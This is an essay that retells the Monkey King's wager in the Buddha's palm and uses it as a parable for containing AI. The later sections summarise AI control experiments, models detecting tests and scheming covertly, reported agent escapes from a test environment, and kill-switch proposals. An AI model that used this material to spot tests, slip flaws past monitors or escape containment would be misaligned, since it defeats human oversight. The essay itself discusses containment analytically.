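# Sun Wukong in the Buddha's Palm as a Parable of AI Containment

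## The wager between the Monkey King and the Buddha

In chapter 7 of the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, the rebel monkey Sun Wukong bets the Buddha that he can jump off the Buddha's open hand. He flies to what he takes for the end of the world, then returns and learns that he never left the palm. The story interests people who think about AI because it resembles the problem of containment, or boxing, which means keeping an AI system in surroundings that limit what it can reach and affect, whatever its goals. Sun Wukong is a hard case for containment because he is a superior agent, meaning one more capable than those trying to hold him.

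### The novel and the question of its author

*Journey to the West* (西遊記, *Xiyou ji*) is a hundred-chapter novel based on a real event. In 627 a monk named Xuanzang left Tang China for India, defying the emperor's ban on travel, and he returned about seventeen years later with Buddhist scriptures. Storytellers and playwrights retold the trip for most of a millennium and gave the monk a monkey as a disciple. By the time of the novel, the monkey had nearly taken over the story, and the first seven chapters are about him alone.

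The earliest edition that scholars generally accept as authentic, published in Nanjing in 1592, does not name its author. Chinese scholars of the early twentieth century attributed the novel to Wu Cheng'en, a minor official who lived from about 1500 to 1582. Yu (2006) gives their reasons in *The Monkey & the Monk*, an abridged English translation. Wu was a capable poet who liked strange tales, he came from Huai'an, whose dialect appears in the book, and a local gazetteer of the 1620s lists a *Xiyou ji* among his works. But no one knows what sort of work that entry refers to, and Japanese and European scholars have continued to question the attribution. Library catalogues still list the novel, including Yu's translation, under Wu's name.

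### The revolt in Heaven

Sun Wukong hatches from a stone on Flower-Fruit Mountain, becomes king of the monkeys there, and learns magic from a Daoist master. He can take seventy-two shapes, does not age, and carries an iron rod that shrinks to the size of a needle so he can keep it in his ear. The Jade Emperor, who rules Heaven, first tries to manage him by putting him in charge of the celestial horses. The monkey finds the post beneath him and leaves, and the troops who go to bring him back fail. The emperor then grants him the title Great Sage, Equal to Heaven, with no salary, and later has him look after the garden of immortal peaches. He eats the peaches, raids the food and wine laid out for a festival, and swallows five gourds of elixir belonging to Laozi, the Daoist sage. A hundred thousand heavenly soldiers cannot subdue him.

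Heaven does catch him once, though summaries often skip this. The emperor's nephew Erlang fights him through a long series of transformations, Laozi drops a metal ring on his head, and Erlang's dog bites him in the leg. In the Chinese text, *西遊記*, the captors then run a hooked knife through his breastbone so he can no longer change shape.

Heaven cannot kill the monkey. Axes, swords, fire and thunderbolts do not hurt him. Laozi works out that the peaches, wine and elixir the monkey stole from Heaven's badly guarded stores have fused inside him and given him a body like diamond. Laozi shuts him in an alchemist's furnace for forty-nine days, expecting ashes, but the monkey crouches in the wind compartment, where there is smoke but no fire, and survives with permanently red eyes. When Laozi opens the furnace to collect his elixir, the monkey leaps out, kicks it over and fights his way almost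 to the throne room. Thirty-six thunder gods surround him there. They can contain him but cannot get near him, and the Jade Emperor then sends two messengers west to ask for the Buddha.

### The bet

The Buddha (Rulai, 如來, in the Chinese; Yu uses the Sanskrit title Tathagata) tells the thunder gods to lower their weapons and asks the monkey what he wants. The monkey wants the Jade Emperor's throne, arguing that kings follow one another and the strongest should have the next turn. The Buddha answers that the emperor has practised religion for 1,750 kalpas of 129,600 years each, or some 227 million years, while the monkey is a beast who has only just acquired human form. The monkey replies that long practice does not entitle anyone to stay for ever, and that there will be no peace if the emperor will not move out.

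The Buddha then asks what powers the monkey has to justify such a claim. The monkey lists his transformations and his long life, and adds that one somersault through the clouds carries him 108,000 *li*. *The Origin of Sun Wukong’s Cloud Somersault*, an essay on the blog Journey to the West Research, converts this to about 54,000 kilometres, a third more than the distance round the Earth. (Yu's abridgment has "miles" where the Chinese has *li*, which makes the leap about three times too long.) Chapter 14 gives the same figure as the distance to the Buddha's temple in India, so the monkey can cover in one leap a journey that will take the monk fourteen years.

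The Buddha bets the monkey that he cannot somersault clear of the Buddha's right palm. If the monkey succeeds, the fighting will end, and the Buddha will ask the Jade Emperor to live in the West and leave the Celestial Palace to the monkey. If he fails, he must return to the world below as a monster and practice for a few more kalpas before he quarrels again, but the terms don't include imprisonment.

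The monkey thinks the Buddha a fool, since his own leap covers 108,000 *li* and the palm is less than a foot across. He still asks whether the offer will stand. The Chinese wording is closer to asking whether the Buddha has the authority to make it, a fair question when the throne belongs to somebody else. The Buddha says that he has. He holds out his right hand, about the size of a lotus leaf, and the monkey puts away his rod, hops onto the middle of it, announces that he is off, and vanishes. The Buddha follows him with his "eye of wisdom" and sees him whirling onward without a pause.

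After a while the monkey comes to five flesh-pink pillars holding up a mass of green air. He decides that he has reached the end of the road and that the throne is his. Then he wonders how he will prove it. He plucks out a hair, turns it into a brush full of ink, and writes on the middle pillar, "The Great Sage, Equal to Heaven, has made a tour of this place." He also urinates at the foot of the first pillar. Then he somersaults back, lands on the palm, and tells the Buddha to have the palace handed over.

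The Buddha calls the monkey a "pisshead ape" and says that he never left the hand. The monkey confidently offers to take the Buddha to the edge of Heaven and show him the writing. The Buddha replies that he only needs to look down. The monkey sees his own inscription on the middle finger of the Buddha's right hand, and the fork between the thumb and first finger smells of monkey urine.

### The second jump and the mountain

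In the wager scene, the monkey does not accept that he has lost when he sees his words on the Buddha's finger. He protests that he wrote them on the pillars that hold up the sky, so they cannot be on a finger. He suggests that the Buddha may have used magic to foresee what he would write, refuses to believe what he sees, and wants to go back and check. Short retellings tend to skip this step and go straight from the finger to the mountain, as does the Buddha when he reports the affair to his followers in chapter 8.

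The monkey has some reason to suspect a trick. His handwriting in the wrong place could mean that he never went where he thought he went, but he has lived among magicians long enough to take tricks seriously. A second trip might even have given him useful evidence. The Buddha acts only when the monkey crouches to jump, turning his hand over and pushing him out through the western gate of Heaven. The five fingers become five joined mountains, one each for metal, wood, water, fire and earth, the "five phases" of Chinese cosmology. Five Phases Mountain (五行山) pins the monkey with just enough weight to hold him.

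Under the terms of the bet, the monkey was free to go home and be a monster if he lost. The chapter does not address whether the Buddha broke his word by imprisoning him. One can say in the Buddha's defence that the monkey was refusing the result and was already on his way to dispute it. But the Buddha had told his followers before setting out that he was going to deal with a demon and rescue the throne, so he probably never meant to let the monkey walk away. The monkey seems to see it the same way, since in chapter 14 he attributes his imprisonment to rebellion and disobedience and does not mention the bet.

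The Buddha adds the famous seal only later, when the gods are a little drunk at their celebratory banquet and an inspector reports that the monkey has worked his head out. The Buddha tells them not to worry and takes from his sleeve a strip bearing six gold characters, the mantra *Om mani padme hum*. He sends his disciple Ananda to stick it on a square rock at the summit. The mountain takes root and its seams close, leaving the prisoner room to breathe and to move his hands a little. Before going home, the Buddha posts guards with orders to feed the monkey iron pellets and melted copper, and tells them that someone will come to free him when his sentence is over.

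About five hundred years later, the monk Xuanzang, whom the novel usually calls Tripitaka, passes the mountain on his way to India and hears the monkey shouting that his master has come. The monkey explains that the bodhisattva Guanyin has already visited him and that he has promised to guard the pilgrim. Tripitaka objects that he has no axe or drill to free him. The monkey tells him where the seal is and says that lifting it will be enough. When a hunter in the party wonders whether this is true, the monkey shouts back that he would not dare to lie.

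Tripitaka has no other way to judge the monkey, so he prays for the strip to come away if the monkey is meant to be his disciple and to hold if he is a cruel monster deceiving him. It comes off effortlessly. The monkey asks everyone to stand much further back, and then the mountain splits open. He is still violent after his release, so he ends up wearing a gold headband that tightens when the monk recites a spell, but he serves to the end of the journey. In the last chapter, the Buddha who buried him promotes him to "Buddha Victorious in Strife", and the headband has vanished.

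### Four features of the plot

Later arguments about holding a superior agent lean on a few particulars of this plot, and it is easy to misremember them.

The Monkey King agreed to the terms. Soldiers, an execution block and a furnace had all failed to stop him, but he finally put down his weapon and stood where the Buddha wanted him because he was certain he would win the bet. The offer worked because he was strong and knew it. A weaker or more timid creature might have asked why anyone would stake a throne on such an easy jump.

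Sun Wukong was also wrong about where the boundary lay, which is a different failing from being too weak to cross it. His leap was as long as he said, and the hand looked as small as he thought. The novel never explains whether the hand grew to contain the leap or the distance was an illusion. When he reached the Buddha's five fingers, he mistook them for the edge of the world.

Sun Wukong deserves some credit for thinking to collect evidence before anyone challenged him. The evidence was genuine, but his writing on the pillars could show only that he had reached them. He assumed the pillars stood outside the Buddha's hand, and no mark he made on them could test that assumption. Once he learned that they were the Buddha's fingers, his inscription became the best evidence that he had never left the hand.

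The Monkey King's lasting prison was the mountain. The palm held him only for one trip out and back, while he moved as he liked, believed himself free and was mistaken about where he was. After the bet was over, the Buddha forced him under the mountain, which had a seal on top and guards around it. He could barely move there, though he knew exactly where he was, and he stayed for five centuries, with his release already planned. Reading the open hand as a picture of permanent confinement therefore confuses the palm with the mountain.

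### Other versions of the capture

Other tellings separate the bet from the prison, or drop one of them. In a puppet play from Quanzhou, in Fujian, the monkey makes the same wager with the Buddha and is defeated under a "Five-Fingers Mountain", but he serves his sentence at the bottom of a magic well 10,000 *zhang* deep (literally, nearly 32 kilometres), which cancels his powers. Tripitaka recites a mantra to remove the Buddha's seal from the cover and hauls him up with a sash. This summary comes from ryin-silverfish, in *Archive #45*, who calls it very rough. The script was first written down under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), but its contents suggest a date well before the novel, so the wager may be older than the 1592 text. An early-Ming stage play has no palm in the scholar Dudbridge's synopsis, which Journey to the West Research's *Archive #1* reproduces. Guanyin captures the monkey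 and shuts him under his own Flower-Fruit Mountain, and when Tripitaka lets him out, the monkey first tries to eat him. The date of that play is in doubt, and parts of it may borrow from the novel. The best-known modern change is in the 1961 animated film *Havoc in Heaven*, which, according to the Association for Chinese Animation Studies' *Monkey King and Chinese Animation* (2018), turned the monkey into a revolutionary hero and replaced his capture with a victory.

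## The saying and the ways the story has been read

Chinese speakers sum up the wager in the saying 跳不出如来佛的手掌心 (*tiào bù chū Rúláifó de shǒuzhǎngxīn*), "cannot jump out of the Buddha's palm". They use it to describe someone who cannot escape another person's control.

The saying's verb comes from the monkey's own question. Just before the bet, he looks at the small hand and asks 如何跳不出去 ("How could I possibly not jump clear of it?"), in the Chinese that Journey to the West Research prints beside Yu's English. The saying makes a stronger claim than chapter 7 supports. 跳出 means "jump out", and putting 不 ("not") in the middle makes it mean "unable to jump out". To say only that he failed that day, a speaker would use 没跳出. In the novel, the Buddha stops him before his second jump, so nobody finds out whether that one would have cleared the hand.

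### Variants and meaning

The wording of the line varies. Many people replace 跳不出 with 逃不出 (*táobùchū*), "cannot escape", which drops the image of jumping. 逃不出 is an ordinary phrase, and HB Reader's *逃不出 táobùchū*, an entry in an online glossary of Buddhist writing, lists uses of it in essays on impermanence and on facing death. The palm can be 手掌心, 手心 or just 掌心.

The line also has a two-part form, 孙悟空翻筋斗——跳不出如来佛的手掌心, "Sun Wukong turns somersaults: he can't jump out of the Buddha's palm". Chinese sayings of this kind are called *xiehouyu*. Chiculture, a Hong Kong website, explains that the first part works like a riddle and the second answers it, as in "a clay Bodhisattva fording a river—cannot guarantee his own safety". If the saying is familiar, the speaker can say only the first part and let the listener supply the second.

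The shortest version of the saying is 五指山, "Five-Finger Mountain", as in the threat 逃不出我的五指山, "you can't escape my Five-Finger Mountain". ryin-silverfish gives it as another name for Five Phases Mountain. It's handy, but it conflates the palm with the mountain.

Dictionaries explain the saying through its last word, "palm". Jyut Dictionary, which compiles entries from several other dictionaries, lists "sphere of control" as a figurative meaning of 掌心 and "realm of someone's control" under 手掌心. Wiktionary gives "influence; sphere of control" as a sense of 手心. P8nda, a dictionary for learners, refers to the story, explaining that to be in someone's palm is to be completely under their control, "like a monkey on the Buddha's palm". These definitions do not cover whether the person should have that control.

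### Who says it to whom

Powerful people use the saying as a boast, usually replacing the Buddha's palm with their own. Jyut Dictionary's Cantonese example is 你逃唔出我嘅手掌心, literally "you can't escape my palm". Its Mandarin example translates a line from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem" (1893). Sherlock Holmes expects that in three days Professor Moriarty and the chief members of his gang will be "in the hands of the police", but Moriarty escapes when the police round up the gang. In the Chinese translation of Holmes's line, they fall into the police's 手掌心 (palm).

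Mao Zedong used the episode as a warning in *On Protracted War*, a series of lectures from 1938, when Japanese armies had already taken Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing. He compared the worldwide front against Germany, Italy and Japan to the Buddha's hand. He said this hand would turn into Five Phases Mountain and bury the fascist aggressors, whom he called modern Sun Wukongs, for good. Mao's side was losing, so he was predicting a victory. He also had to change the ending, since the novel frees the monkey after five hundred years.

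Other people say it to mock someone who has already lost. In a post on the Chinese-language forum Vava8 dated 23 October 2026, a user called 空行菩提 uses it to mock Sun Wukong himself. The user laughs at "Brother Monkey" and asks who would have thought he'd see this day too, then says he couldn't jump out of the palm and is now under Five-Finger Mountain with a five-hundred-year sentence.

The captive can also use the saying, with a sigh. An older saying, 猢猻入布袋 ("the monkey goes into the cloth sack"), has been used this way. The idiom dictionary of Taiwan's Ministry of Education explains it as a wild nature coming under restraint, and quotes an anecdote by the eleventh-century writer Ouyang Xiu. When the court ordered the poet Mei Yaochen to work on a history of the Tang dynasty, Mei told his wife that he was a monkey going into a sack. The dictionary's other example comes from a collection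 of stories about Chan (Zen) masters. A monk asks the master Baiyun Zhizuo a question, gets a question in reply, and says that in that case he will go back to the hall. The master remarks that the monkey has gone into the sack. Chinese writers were therefore using the image of a captive monkey for both captives and captors centuries before the 1592 edition of the novel. Unlike Mei, who knew what he was getting into, Sun Wukong thinks he has won while he is still in the Buddha's palm.

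Chinese speakers took a second phrase from the same scene. The inscription on the pillar reads 齐天大圣到此一游, and Moegirlpedia, a Chinese fan encyclopedia, puts it at the top of its article on the monkey. 到此一游, "was here", is now the stock phrase for tourist graffiti. In May 2013, a photograph of the phrase scratched into a relief in the temple at Luxor, with a Nanjing schoolboy's name, caused an outcry in China.

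### The monkey as the restless mind

The older reading, in which the monkey represents the restless mind, appears in the chapter's own title, 八卦爐中逃大聖 五行山下定心猿. In the first half, the Great Sage escapes from the furnace. In the second, the "mind-monkey" (心猿) comes to rest under Five Phases Mountain. The mind-monkey is a Buddhist image for thoughts that jump from one thing to the next like a monkey among branches. The verb 定, "settle", is also the Chinese Buddhist term for meditative concentration. A poem in the same chapter explicitly equates the mind with the monkey and recommends tying it up firmly.

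Moegirlpedia adds an argument from the five phases, in which fire corresponds to the heart. The Chinese word for heart (心) also means mind. Laozi's furnace smelts the monkey in fire, which makes him the heart's monkey. His name also fits, since Wukong means "awakened to emptiness" and he has to spend his life learning emptiness. On this reading, his education begins with his capture. He stops leaping, and five centuries later he is ready to walk to India at a monk's pace.

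Journey to the West Research traces the length of Sun Wukong's leap, 108,000 *li*, to the *Platform Sutra*, a Chan scripture in which the master Huineng says that the Buddha's paradise is that far away for people of lesser ability. The hundred thousand stands for ten evils, including stealing, greed and delusion, and the eight thousand for eight wrongs. Someone who gets rid of them arrives in the snap of a finger. The essay therefore reads the cloud somersault as a metaphor for instant enlightenment and warns against taking the distance literally.

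The essay's reading can be taken a step further. If the distance is moral, then Sun Wukong, who has just robbed Heaven's orchard and stolen Laozi's elixir, is held in the palm by his own character and cannot escape by jumping farther or faster. It would then matter much less whether the Buddha's hand grew or the journey was an illusion, a question the novel leaves open.

Some readers still use the story this way. After a few lines teasing the monkey, the Vava8 post turns to how someone under the mountain can get free. It says everyone who practises Buddhism should think about this personally, and asks what they are practising for if they don't. The aim is to leave the three realms, the Buddhist term for the whole world of birth and death. In this reading, the monkey stands for the reader and his prison for ordinary life.

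The teacher Thich Nhat Hanh gives a reason to hesitate before taking the mind-monkey as a model for controlling somebody else, in a passage from the 1970s that the database The Mind is a Metaphor reproduces. Sutras sometimes speak of binding the monkey, he writes, and they mean taking hold of the mind. But once the mind is continually aware of itself, it is no longer like a monkey, and there never was a second mind following the first with a rope. The discipline in this reading is self-discipline, and the story's two characters, the Buddha and the monkey, represent two conditions of one mind.

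It is hard to know how much of this the novel's first readers saw. Wang's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Allegory and Chinese Literature*, follows three hundred years of commentaries that treated the novel almost as scripture. The reformer Hu Shih dismissed them in a 1921 preface, and he later told American readers that the book was one of "good humor, profound nonsense". Since the late 1970s, Yu and the scholar Andrew Plaks have revived the religious interpretation. The allegory is hard to dismiss in this particular chapter because the novelist put it in the chapter's title. Still, Hu was right that a commentator can find doctrine in anything, and a scene that depends on the smell of monkey urine should also be read as comedy.

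### The monkey as a rebel

In the modern reading, the monkey is a hero who stands up to an unjust order, and the palm is the authority that crushes him. The online dictionary 漢典 reflects this reading. It describes him as rebellious and scornful of the world of the gods and its order, and adds that people use his name for anyone of great ability. It also describes him as fierce and unbeatable when he made havoc in Heaven, before he escorted the monk to India, but omits his defeat by the Buddha.

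Lai (1994), in *From Protean Ape to Handsome Saint*, calls Sun Wukong a Chinese Prometheus and connects his revolt with an ancient tradition in which the demigods of the Xia strike back at the Zhou god of Heaven who displaced them. Lai adds that the revolt and the pilgrimage were once separate stories, and that the revolt can still stand alone. He suggests that Albert Camus might have preferred to leave the monkey chained under his rock rather than see him become a pious pilgrim. But Lai argues that the novel does not allow this, because the monkey is destined to change from a rebel into a pilgrim.

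How the story is read therefore depends a lot on where the teller stops. The animated film *Havoc in Heaven* ends before the Buddha arrives, replacing the monkey's capture with a victory. In the second part, finished in 1964, the monkey bursts out of the furnace and wrecks the palace, the Jade Emperor flees, and the monkey goes home to Flower-Fruit Mountain. The film has no bet, no palm and no mountain on top of him, so a viewer who knew only this version would not know what the saying was about.

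An AI-made short film from October 2026 restores the palm but changes why Sun Wukong ends up under it. *取经路上，AI又整新活了* (2026), a report by the Nanjing news outlet 紫牛新闻, describes the 83-second film, 齐天大圣 ("Great Sage, Equal to Heaven"). Sun Wukong fights the gods again, this time to protect ordinary people. At the end, the Buddha's giant palm comes down from the sky. He could flee, but there are people on the ground below, so he goes up to meet the palm and ends up under Five Phases Mountain.

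According to 紫牛新闻, the mountain is Wukong's punishment for a failed revolt in the novel, but becomes a sacrifice he chooses in the film. The palm changes from a boundary he fails to recognise in chapter 7 to a weapon in plain view, and he knows exactly what it will do to him. The film flatters Wukong by removing his mistake, which was the most interesting thing about the original scene. The Buddha also looks much worse, since he is now willing to bring his hand down on a crowd.

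The same report covers *后西游记*, an AI-made television serial set a thousand years after the pilgrimage. People have misinterpreted the scriptures the monkey helped to fetch, and a new stone monkey has to go west to look for the truth. In the serial, even the pilgrimage, which justified the capture in the older reading, was not a lasting solution.

### Strength and right

Using the palm as an image of control, over an AI system or anything else, assumes that the holder is already strong enough. That is a fair assumption in the novel, where the holder is the Buddha, but the saying doesn't help us judge whether another holder is strong enough. Holmes was sure of the police, but he was wrong about the one man who mattered most. Mao was right about the Axis powers, but it took seven more years of war to show it.

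The saying also doesn't show that the holder is right, since a blackmailer could use it as easily as a detective. Mao himself did not always side with the Buddha. In his poem of November 1961, the monkey swings his rod and clears the dust from the sky, though by then he is the monk's bodyguard and is fighting a demon. Neither of the two readings of the episode justifies holding a prisoner. In the allegory, the Buddha has every right to hold the monkey, but only because they belong to the same mind, and a person training their own attention is in a very different position from a guard with a prisoner. The rebel reading does have a guard and a prisoner, but its audience sides with the prisoner.

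## Chinese uses of the story for AI, and the case that a stronger agent can be held

Nobody prominent, in China or abroad, seems to have used the Buddha's palm as a picture of holding an AI system. The closest example is the 83-second film of October 2026 in which the monkey flies up to meet the palm, but it used AI only to make the pictures. The serial *后西游记* used AI in the same way. According to 紫牛新闻, a team of more than a hundred people finished its first batch of episodes in a little over three months, at about 900,000 yuan per episode.

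The gap is odd, given how well known the saying is and how much Chinese journalists wrote in 2026 about AI systems escaping confinement. The reason may be that anyone who says AI cannot leave the palm has to say whose palm it is, and a company or ministry that named itself would sound like a villain boasting to an audience that has loved the monkey since childhood. No Chinese author has made the case for the palm as a model of containment. The reading fits the story, but support for it has to come from people who were writing about something else.

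A different line associated with the novel does appear in writing about AI. A 2020 Xinmin Weekly article on face-swapping software used the proverb 魔高一尺道高一丈, "the demon grows a foot, the Way grows ten", to say that tools for detecting fakes would keep ahead of tools for making them. In chapter 50 of *Journey to the West*, the demon instead grows ten feet for every foot the Way grows, as a warning that a practitioner's temptations grow faster than his discipline. People selling a defence prefer to quote the magazine's more optimistic version.

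### Cars, horses and cages

Chinese articles about restraining AI often compare it to a car. Liu Fawei (2026), in *管住AI解决问题的能力* ("Controlling AI's ability to solve problems"), a commentary for the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, borrows a comparison from the Turing Award winner Martin Hellman, who likened humanity to a driver who has only just got a licence and has somehow acquired a 500-horsepower sports car. Liu wants traffic rules for the car, and worries less about its speed than about a driver who has never practised braking. Reinhard Scholl, who founded the United Nations programme AI for Good, also drew a parallel with traffic rules in BBC Chinese's *人工智能大爆发后的监管命题* (2025). The reporter added that cars still kill more than a million people a year despite such rules.

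Two writers compare controlling AI to controlling a car, but they emphasise different parts. 雨谷 (2026), in *AI越狱、硅谷慌了，人类到底在害怕什么？* ("AI breaks out, Silicon Valley panics: what are people afraid of?"), discussed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,346 AI company employees had signed by 4 August. He stressed that the signatories wanted the ability to brake and were not asking anyone to brake at once. Five days later the blogger 科技小蘑菇 (2026), in *谈到人工智能，为什么“失控”才是目标？* ("Why is 'loss of control' the goal?"), preferred the image of the steering wheel, which he or she credited to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

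A car has no plans of its own, so these images put all the intention in the driver. That suits the crimes Liu has in mind, such as using AI-generated video of a face to get past an identity check. Guangming Daily's *为AI创新系好“第一粒扣子”* (2026) opens with the same kind of fraud and calls for AI's "first button" to be fastened properly, since a mistake at the top of a coat carries on to the bottom. Neither image accounts for a machine that works out its own way to a goal.

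The horse is a slightly better metaphor because a horse can want to go somewhere else. Xinmin Weekly raised the concern that AI could become a 脱缰野马, a wild horse that has slipped its reins, and Beijing Review used a similar image in its English headline, *Reining in AI Power* (2026). But the image of a rider holding the reins conveniently assumes that someone is already in control and can feel every pull.

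Prison images became common in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. In CCTV News's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report on how countries might work together to hold the boundary, Liu Dian of Fudan University calls the incident a prison break (越狱). 雨谷 asks who wants to put AI in a cage, and later writes of shackles. Like the palm story, these images give the machine aims and an interest in leaving. But a prisoner knows he is confined, whereas Sun Wukong thought he was already outside.

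Liu Fawei's article recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies try things out in a space that the regulator controls and learns from. This is closer to the Buddha's palm, though Liu doesn't connect it with the story. The regulator watches the companies as the Buddha watches Sun Wukong, but the companies, unlike Sun Wukong, have been told.

### The headband

The novel has another device for controlling the monkey that works quite differently. In chapter 14, soon after Tripitaka frees him from the mountain, six robbers stop them on the road and the monkey kills them all. Tripitaka scolds him at length. The monkey, who can't stand being nagged, somersaults away and leaves the monk alone with the luggage.

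An old woman then comes up the road carrying a silk shirt and a cap with a gold band inside it. She gives them to Tripitaka, teaches him a spell, and tells him to keep it secret. If his disciple comes back and misbehaves, Tripitaka need only recite it. She turns into a beam of light as she leaves, and he realises that she was the bodhisattva Guanyin.

The monkey has meanwhile stopped for tea with the Dragon King of the Eastern Ocean, who persuades him to go back. When he returns, he finds the cap in the luggage and admires it. Tripitaka, who is usually strict about his vows, lies to him that whoever wears it can recite scripture without having to learn it. The monkey puts it on. Tripitaka begins the spell under his breath, and the monkey rolls on the ground with a splitting headache. He tears the cap to pieces, but the band inside it has taken root on his head. He wedges his iron rod under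 the band to prise it off, and Tripitaka, afraid that it will break, recites the spell again.

When the monkey understands where the pain comes from, he promises to obey, but then lifts his rod to hit Tripitaka. Tripitaka recites the spell again, and the monkey says he will go and beat Guanyin instead. Tripitaka points out that he learned the spell from Guanyin, so she presumably knows it too. The monkey then gives in and agrees to go west.

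In modern Chinese the name of the spell, 紧箍咒, also means any restriction that somebody imposes and others resent, so 给AI戴上紧箍咒, "putting the headband spell on AI", is a ready-made way to talk about a new law. Liu Fawei, 雨谷 and 科技小蘑菇 all wrote about restraint without using the phrase. The idiom leaves out the monk and slightly confuses his spell with the headband. Its verb, 戴, means to wear, which fits the band on the monkey's head but not the spell the monk recites.

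That matters because the headband works only through the monk, Tripitaka. The palm limited where the monkey could go without needing his cooperation or even his knowledge. The headband lets him go anywhere and hurts him only during or after an act, and only if Tripitaka notices, objects and can speak. Tripitaka spends much of the book tied up in monsters' caves, where he can't use the headband. He also doesn't always judge well enough to be trusted with it. In chapter 27 a demon comes to the pilgrims disguised as a girl, then as an old woman, then as an old man. The monkey sees through each disguise and strikes, but Tripitaka believes he is murdering villagers, tortures him with the headband and dismisses him. When the monkey asks him to take the band off before he leaves, Tripitaka admits that Guanyin never taught him a spell for loosening it.

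In chapter 58 the band fails in another way, when an impostor copies the monkey's shape so exactly that nobody can tell the two apart. Guanyin quietly recites the spell to see which one is in pain, but both fall down clutching their heads.

Proposals for an AI off switch resemble the headband. 雨谷 describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would require an emergency shutdown mechanism for any AI system that cost more than $100 million to train, and would let government departments order a shutdown. Someone would still have to notice the trouble in time, judge it correctly and give the order.

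In an essay summarised by Ding in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang sets out conditions for surviving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. One is a kind of self-destruction bomb that would go off if the system tried to modify its own program. It would not depend on someone like Tripitaka, who could be asleep or talked out of using it. But the bomb can only destroy the system, whereas Tripitaka can stop reciting when the monkey apologises. It also responds to only the one offence its designers anticipated, so a system that did terrible things with its original program intact would never set it off. Zhao also wanted energy so plentiful that people and machines would have no reason to fight over it, and a new world politics based on the old Chinese idea of "all under heaven" (天下).

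### The case for the palm

The palm appeals to anyone who has to deal with a superior agent because the Buddha never competes with the monkey at what the monkey does well. Erlang tried to match him transformation for transformation, and needed a metal ring and a dog to capture him. The Buddha stands still. The monkey can leap as far as he claims, but this doesn't get him out of the palm, because the length of his leap has no bearing on where the palm's edge lies.

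Something similar holds for software. A system may write better code than any of its owners and still send messages only through a connection that somebody has given it. It runs on machines that someone owns and pays to power. 科技小蘑菇 complains that AI companies describe their models as if they were hurricanes or volcanoes. He argues that people make every "escape" possible by deciding to lower a safety threshold, open access to the internet or design the test environment in a certain way. He means this as an accusation, but it is also good news for containment, since people could improve the boundaries they set badly.

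The owners of an AI system also control the evidence it receives. Sun Wukong had eyes, so the Buddha had to show him something that looked like pillars. A language model learns about its surroundings from the text and images that reach it, and in a test, the testers supply all of these. If the model leaves a mark to prove where it has been, it does so in a file system the testers built. They can see the mark and search the laboratory's logs, much as the Buddha followed Sun Wukong with his eye of wisdom.

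Engineers have one advantage over the Buddha, who had to stop the monkey's second jump by force once the monkey had seen the finger. They can delete a copy of an AI that has learned too much, start another from an earlier point, and run the same scene a thousand times with small changes.

Repetition makes the palm useful as a test as well as a barrier. The monkey believed he was alone, so he behaved freely, and his behaviour was informative. He defaced one pillar and relieved himself against another. Then, convinced that he had won, he returned to the Buddha's hand to claim his prize under the terms of the bet, when he could have gone straight to the throne room and attacked the people there. A guard deciding how far to trust him would want to know about both the vandalism and the return.

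Researchers in the field of AI control have run experiments on holding a stronger agent. *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) studied how to get useful work out of a strong model on the assumption that it is trying to cheat. GPT-4, the strong and untrusted model, wrote solutions to programming problems. GPT-3.5, weaker but trusted, checked the work, and the researchers could send a limited amount of it to skilled people. One team designed the checking procedures, while another chose how GPT-4 would misbehave, aiming to slip a hidden flaw past the checks. Procedures that combined the weak model with a little human attention did substantially better than simple baselines. The safety came from these procedures, which determined who checked each piece of GPT-4's work and what was done with it.

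Both of those models are now outdated, and the gap in ability between them was small compared with the gap between Sun Wukong and a heavenly foot soldier. The experiment supports a claim about holding an agent somewhat stronger than the model that checks it. It can't settle whether the same procedures would hold an agent that also far surpassed the skilled people. The story doesn't help with that question, because the Buddha was always stronger than Sun Wukong.

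The palm also has a commercial drawback, because it works only for an agent that nobody needs for anything. The Buddha had no errand for the monkey at that point, so he lost nothing by closing his hand. AI companies sell agents that do things in the world, and customers want them connected to it. 雨谷 quotes Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, who says the whole industry is systematically giving up safety by handing agents more tools and wider permissions. A company that does this can still contain its agents, but it is loosening that containment to make money. In the novel, too, the headband replaces the palm once the monkey has work to do outside.

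### Whether the agent knows where it is

Sun Wukong never suspects on the way out that the pillars are the Buddha's fingers, but a modern AI system might well suspect that it is being tested. If it recognises a test, testers may learn little from its good behaviour there about what it would do elsewhere.

Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be one about 83 times in 100. Guessing would score 0.5, and people who tried the same task scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents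 carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for containment because agents are the systems that most need it.

The experiment is limited because the researchers asked the question outright, and a model that can answer when asked may not do so unprompted while it works. The human score also shows that much of the problem lies in the tests. If people can usually spot the tests, the pillars are not very convincing. But the models' score dates from 2025, and it would be rash to expect current models to do worse.

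Recognising a test also changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then tested them for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert action for the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that this was probably a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that such awareness lowered the rate of covert action and that unawareness raised it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models' awareness of being tested, but the researchers could not determine how much.

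An agent can also make the reverse of the monkey's mistake. While working in the real world, it may think it is in a test and treat real people's property as part of the test. The story has no such scene, but anyone who trains agents in convincing imitations of the world has to worry about this.

The monkey's suspicion might still help the one holding him. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a possibility he calls anthropic capture. A powerful AI that thinks it may be living in a simulation, whose makers will reward or punish it, could have reason to behave as those makers would want, even if no simulation exists. On this view, the Buddha needn't hide his fingers well, as long as the monkey suspects, wherever he lands, that he might still be on the hand.

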